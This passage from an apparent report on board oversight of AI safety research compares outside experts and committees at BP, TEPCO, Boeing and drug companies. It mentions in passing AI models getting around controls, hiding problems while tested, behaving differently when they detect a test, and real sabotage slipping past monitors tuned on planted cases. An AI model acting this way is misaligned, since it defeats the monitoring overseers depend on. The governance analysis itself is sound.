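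According to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* (2024), a panel covering an unused door came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight on January 5, 2024, while the experts were still at work. Accident investigators found that the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the door panel in place. The experts bear little blame, because they hadn't finished their review and it wasn't their job to investigate particular accidents. They did say that Boeing's quality problems had increased their concerns. The board's safety committee, however, had existed for more than four years by then, and creating it clearly wasn't enough to stop a serious failure on the factory floor.

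The panel also had trouble with its instructions because Congress had asked about the effectiveness of the "measures instituted" by Boeing, which could mean either the company's actions or the ways it measured their results. The experts decided to look for both. A board committee that asks an assessor about an AI developer's "measures" could easily get a list of projects when it wanted evidence that they work.

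### Committees that judge medicines research

Large drug companies spend billions of dollars a year on research that may fail, and several of their boards have a committee to oversee it. AstraZeneca's annual reports describe a Science Committee that assures the board of the quality, competitiveness and integrity of the company's research. Its members talk to research leaders and other scientists, visit laboratories, and examine how the company chooses its projects. Eli Lilly's Science and Technology Committee reviews the company's research goals, new scientific trends and the progress of its drugs. Merck's Research Committee evaluates whether the company's research strategy is working and can recommend that the board change it.

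These duties are much closer to an agenda review than anything in the White House accord. They cover the choice of research, and the directors are often scientists or doctors. AstraZeneca also separates questions from methods, stating in its annual reports that reviewing individual projects isn't the committee's role, although the committee does look at the research side of proposed acquisitions. This makes sense for a company with well over a hundred projects. An AI safety committee probably needs to examine a few research lines more closely, because a single one, like chain-of-thought monitoring, may support most of the company's safety claims.

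We can't tell from the written duties how often such a committee changes anybody's mind. Its members get most of their information from the company's own scientists, although they can meet people below the head of research. They also want to know whether the research will produce drugs that the company can sell. Regulators and customers eventually decide that, but people outside an AI developer may not find out whether its safety research addressed the right problem until something goes wrong. Expert directors can also fail to act on what they read, as shareholders alleged in *Clovis*.

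Clinical trials have a second kind of expert committee, which judges results as they come in. In many large trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. The company isn't told either, because managers who saw early results might be tempted to change the trial. A data monitoring committee, usually a few doctors and statisticians with no other stake in the outcome, looks at the results for each group at agreed times. It then recommends that the company continue, change or stop the trial, normally without revealing the figures.

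The members agree on the rules for stopping the trial before they see the data, partly for mathematical reasons. If a drug does nothing, a standard test run once gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the committee runs the test five times as the data build up and stops at the first positive result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. Statisticians avoid this by demanding much stronger evidence early on. Under one common rule, the first of five tests counts as positive only if chance would produce such a result in about one in 200,000 trials, while the threshold for the last test is about one in 24. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

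A team has the same problem if it tests its new monitor after every small change and tells the board about the first success. The directors could trust a good result more if the team and the committee's assessor agreed beforehand on how many tests would count.

A heart-drug trial also shows why the assumption behind a line of research matters. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with more of these beats were more likely to die. An American trial tested whether this saved lives. In April 1989 the trial's monitoring committee recommended stopping two of the drugs. Of the 730 patients who took them, 56 had died, compared with 22 of the 725 who took a placebo. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, so anyone judging them by that measure would have called them a success. A monitor that catches nearly all planted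 sabotage could fail in the same way if real sabotage looks different.

A data monitoring committee is a good model for judging a single line of research. It has the raw data, a narrow question and rules written in advance. It doesn't help find gaps in a research agenda, because its members can't tell a company to study another disease. The company usually chooses and pays the members, and it can reject their recommendation, though doing so would carry considerable risk for the company if patients were then harmed.

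It is hard to establish whether either kind of committee improves results, because trials with a monitoring committee tend to be larger and riskier than those without one, and boards decide for themselves whether to have a science committee. Some evidence suggests that closely reviewing the whole research portfolio can help. AstraZeneca studied why its earlier projects had failed, changed how it picked new ones, and later reported that the share of its drug candidates that completed the final stage of trials had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. But this is the company's own account, and other things changed over the same years. Managers also led the work, so the board's committee may have had little to do with the improvement.

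### Access, expertise, independence and scope

| Outside source | Access | Expertise | Independence | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP's independent expert | The five refineries, over several years | A career in the oil industry | BP hired him, but he reported to the chair of the board's committee | Progress on the Baker Panel's recommendations |
| TEPCO's monitoring committee | Meetings with the company and its self-assessments | Former regulators and other nuclear experts | TEPCO's board set it up and disbanded it | TEPCO's reforms |
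| INPO and WANO teams | Repeated visits to working plants | Staff who run similar plants | The industry pays, but no single company is in charge | Plant operations |
| FAA's panel | Documents, surveys and more than 250 interviews | Engineers, airlines, unions and others | Congress required it and the FAA chose the members | Boeing's safety culture and related management |
| Drug companies' science committees | Research leaders, scientists and laboratories | Often scientists or doctors | They are directors of the company | Research strategy |
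| Data monitoring committees | Results for each group in a trial | Doctors and statisticians | The company usually pays, but can't see the early results | One trial |

These outsiders usually had the expertise they needed. Wilson knew refineries and Klein knew reactors. Scope was a bigger problem. BP's next disaster happened in a business that Wilson didn't cover, and the FAA's panel looked at Boeing's culture while the factory was sending out an aircraft with missing bolts. But a wider scope isn't always better, because an assessor who has to look at everything will probably look at most of it badly. The committee should keep the wide view itself and use outsiders for narrower questions.

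The cases also suggest that access matters more than independence, at least for finding problems. Klein was independent enough to criticise TEPCO in public, but had trouble getting accurate information. BP's internal auditors were less independent, but they found hundreds of overdue inspections because they could walk around the refineries and read the records. BP's directors would have learned more from those audits than from a distinguished outsider who saw only the annual summary. Independence matters more when someone has to report the problem or insist that the company fix it.

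The 250 interviews at Boeing may be the easiest practice to copy. An AI developer has hundreds of safety researchers at most, so a small staff could interview all of them within a year. The interviewers could ask each researcher which risk nobody is working on and compare the answers with the official agenda.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The experts in oil, nuclear power and aviation could compare what they saw with established rules. Pressure valves have inspection deadlines, so the Baker Panel could count the overdue ones. The FAA's panel checked Boeing against an international manual on safety management. AI safety research has no such manual, so an outside expert can offer only an opinion, and directors will find it much harder to insist that a developer act on an opinion than that it complete an overdue inspection.

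Those industries also had regulators with inspectors. The Baker Panel notes that federal workplace inspectors visited BP's Toledo refinery in October 2005 and cited it in April 2006 for problems similar to those BP's auditors had found in 2004. Japan's regulator could keep TEPCO's reactors shut, and the FAA can refuse to approve an aircraft. A board that ignored its advisers therefore risked hearing the same criticism from a regulator that could order changes. AI developers have some legal duties on severe risks, but there are few inspectors who could visit them to check compliance.

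The lack of accident statistics may matter less than it seems. BP's managers had years of figures on injuries and incidents, and drew the wrong conclusions from them. Statistics are useful for frequent, minor accidents, but accidents that destroy a refinery are too rare to show a trend. An AI developer would have good statistics on catastrophic failures only after an unacceptable number had occurred. Near misses would be more useful, such as cases where a model tried to get around a control and the monitor caught it.

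The biggest difference from reviewing AI safety research is that most of these reviews concerned equipment and people already at work. A corroded pipe stays corroded until someone replaces it, and the next pipe will corrode for the same reasons. A finding about one AI model may not hold for its successor. BP could sensibly plan on having an expert for five years, but an annual report on an AI developer could arrive after the decision it was meant to inform. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra 14 months after its own researchers helped warn that monitoring might fail. Boards do review research in medicines, but an AI model, unlike a drug, may become better at hiding its problems while it is being tested.

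AI developers also have some advantages over oil companies. An oil company can't repeatedly destroy a refinery to learn which valve fails first, but a developer can run a model thousands of times in a simulated sabotage test. It can also record nearly everything a model does. A committee could therefore ask for experiments that no oil company's board could have ordered, although a model that detects a test may behave differently outside it.

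These cases are therefore better evidence about how information reaches a board than about how directors should judge research. A committee couldn't use them to decide whether to move 13 people from one research line to another.

### Too many failures

Three of the four industries are in this section because they had disasters. Investigators write long reports about disasters but seldom about boards that prevented one. BP, TEPCO and Boeing also brought in most of their outside experts after the damage, when regulators, shareholders and the public were demanding change. That makes it nearly impossible to tell how much the experts contributed to any improvement.

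Reading only disaster reports can be misleading. Suppose that 80 of 100 companies have an outside safety expert who reports to the board. Four of those 80 (5%) have a disaster, as do two of the 20 without an expert (10%), so companies with an expert are half as likely to have a disaster. Somebody who read only the six disaster reports would find an expert in four of them and might decide that experts are useless, or even harmful. To compare the rates, they would also need to know about the 94 companies that nobody investigated.

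The Baker Panel admitted that it read BP's old reports knowing about the Texas City explosion. A warning about equipment there stands out today, but BP's directors read it among warnings about many other places and subjects. A review of an AI developer's research agenda will also contain many warnings, and most of them won't come true.

There are success stories too, but accounts of them have their own biases. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites the utility Scottish Power, which reviewed safety figures in monthly meetings at every level from individual plants to the board. BP's directors didn't have such detailed reporting. Judith Hackitt, then chair of Britain's workplace safety regulator, credited Scottish Power with gains in both safety and profit. But the U.S. agency was looking for a success to recommend, much of the account comes from the company's own staff, and there is no comparable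 company without the meetings to measure it against.

A more useful comparison would follow many similar companies, starting before they had outside experts, and count near misses as well as disasters. Statistical studies of boards make somewhat similar comparisons for profits and earnings, but not for safety research. AI developers could start collecting the evidence now by having each committee record what it asked, what its outside experts found and what management changed. In a few years, someone could compare these records, including those from companies where nothing went wrong.
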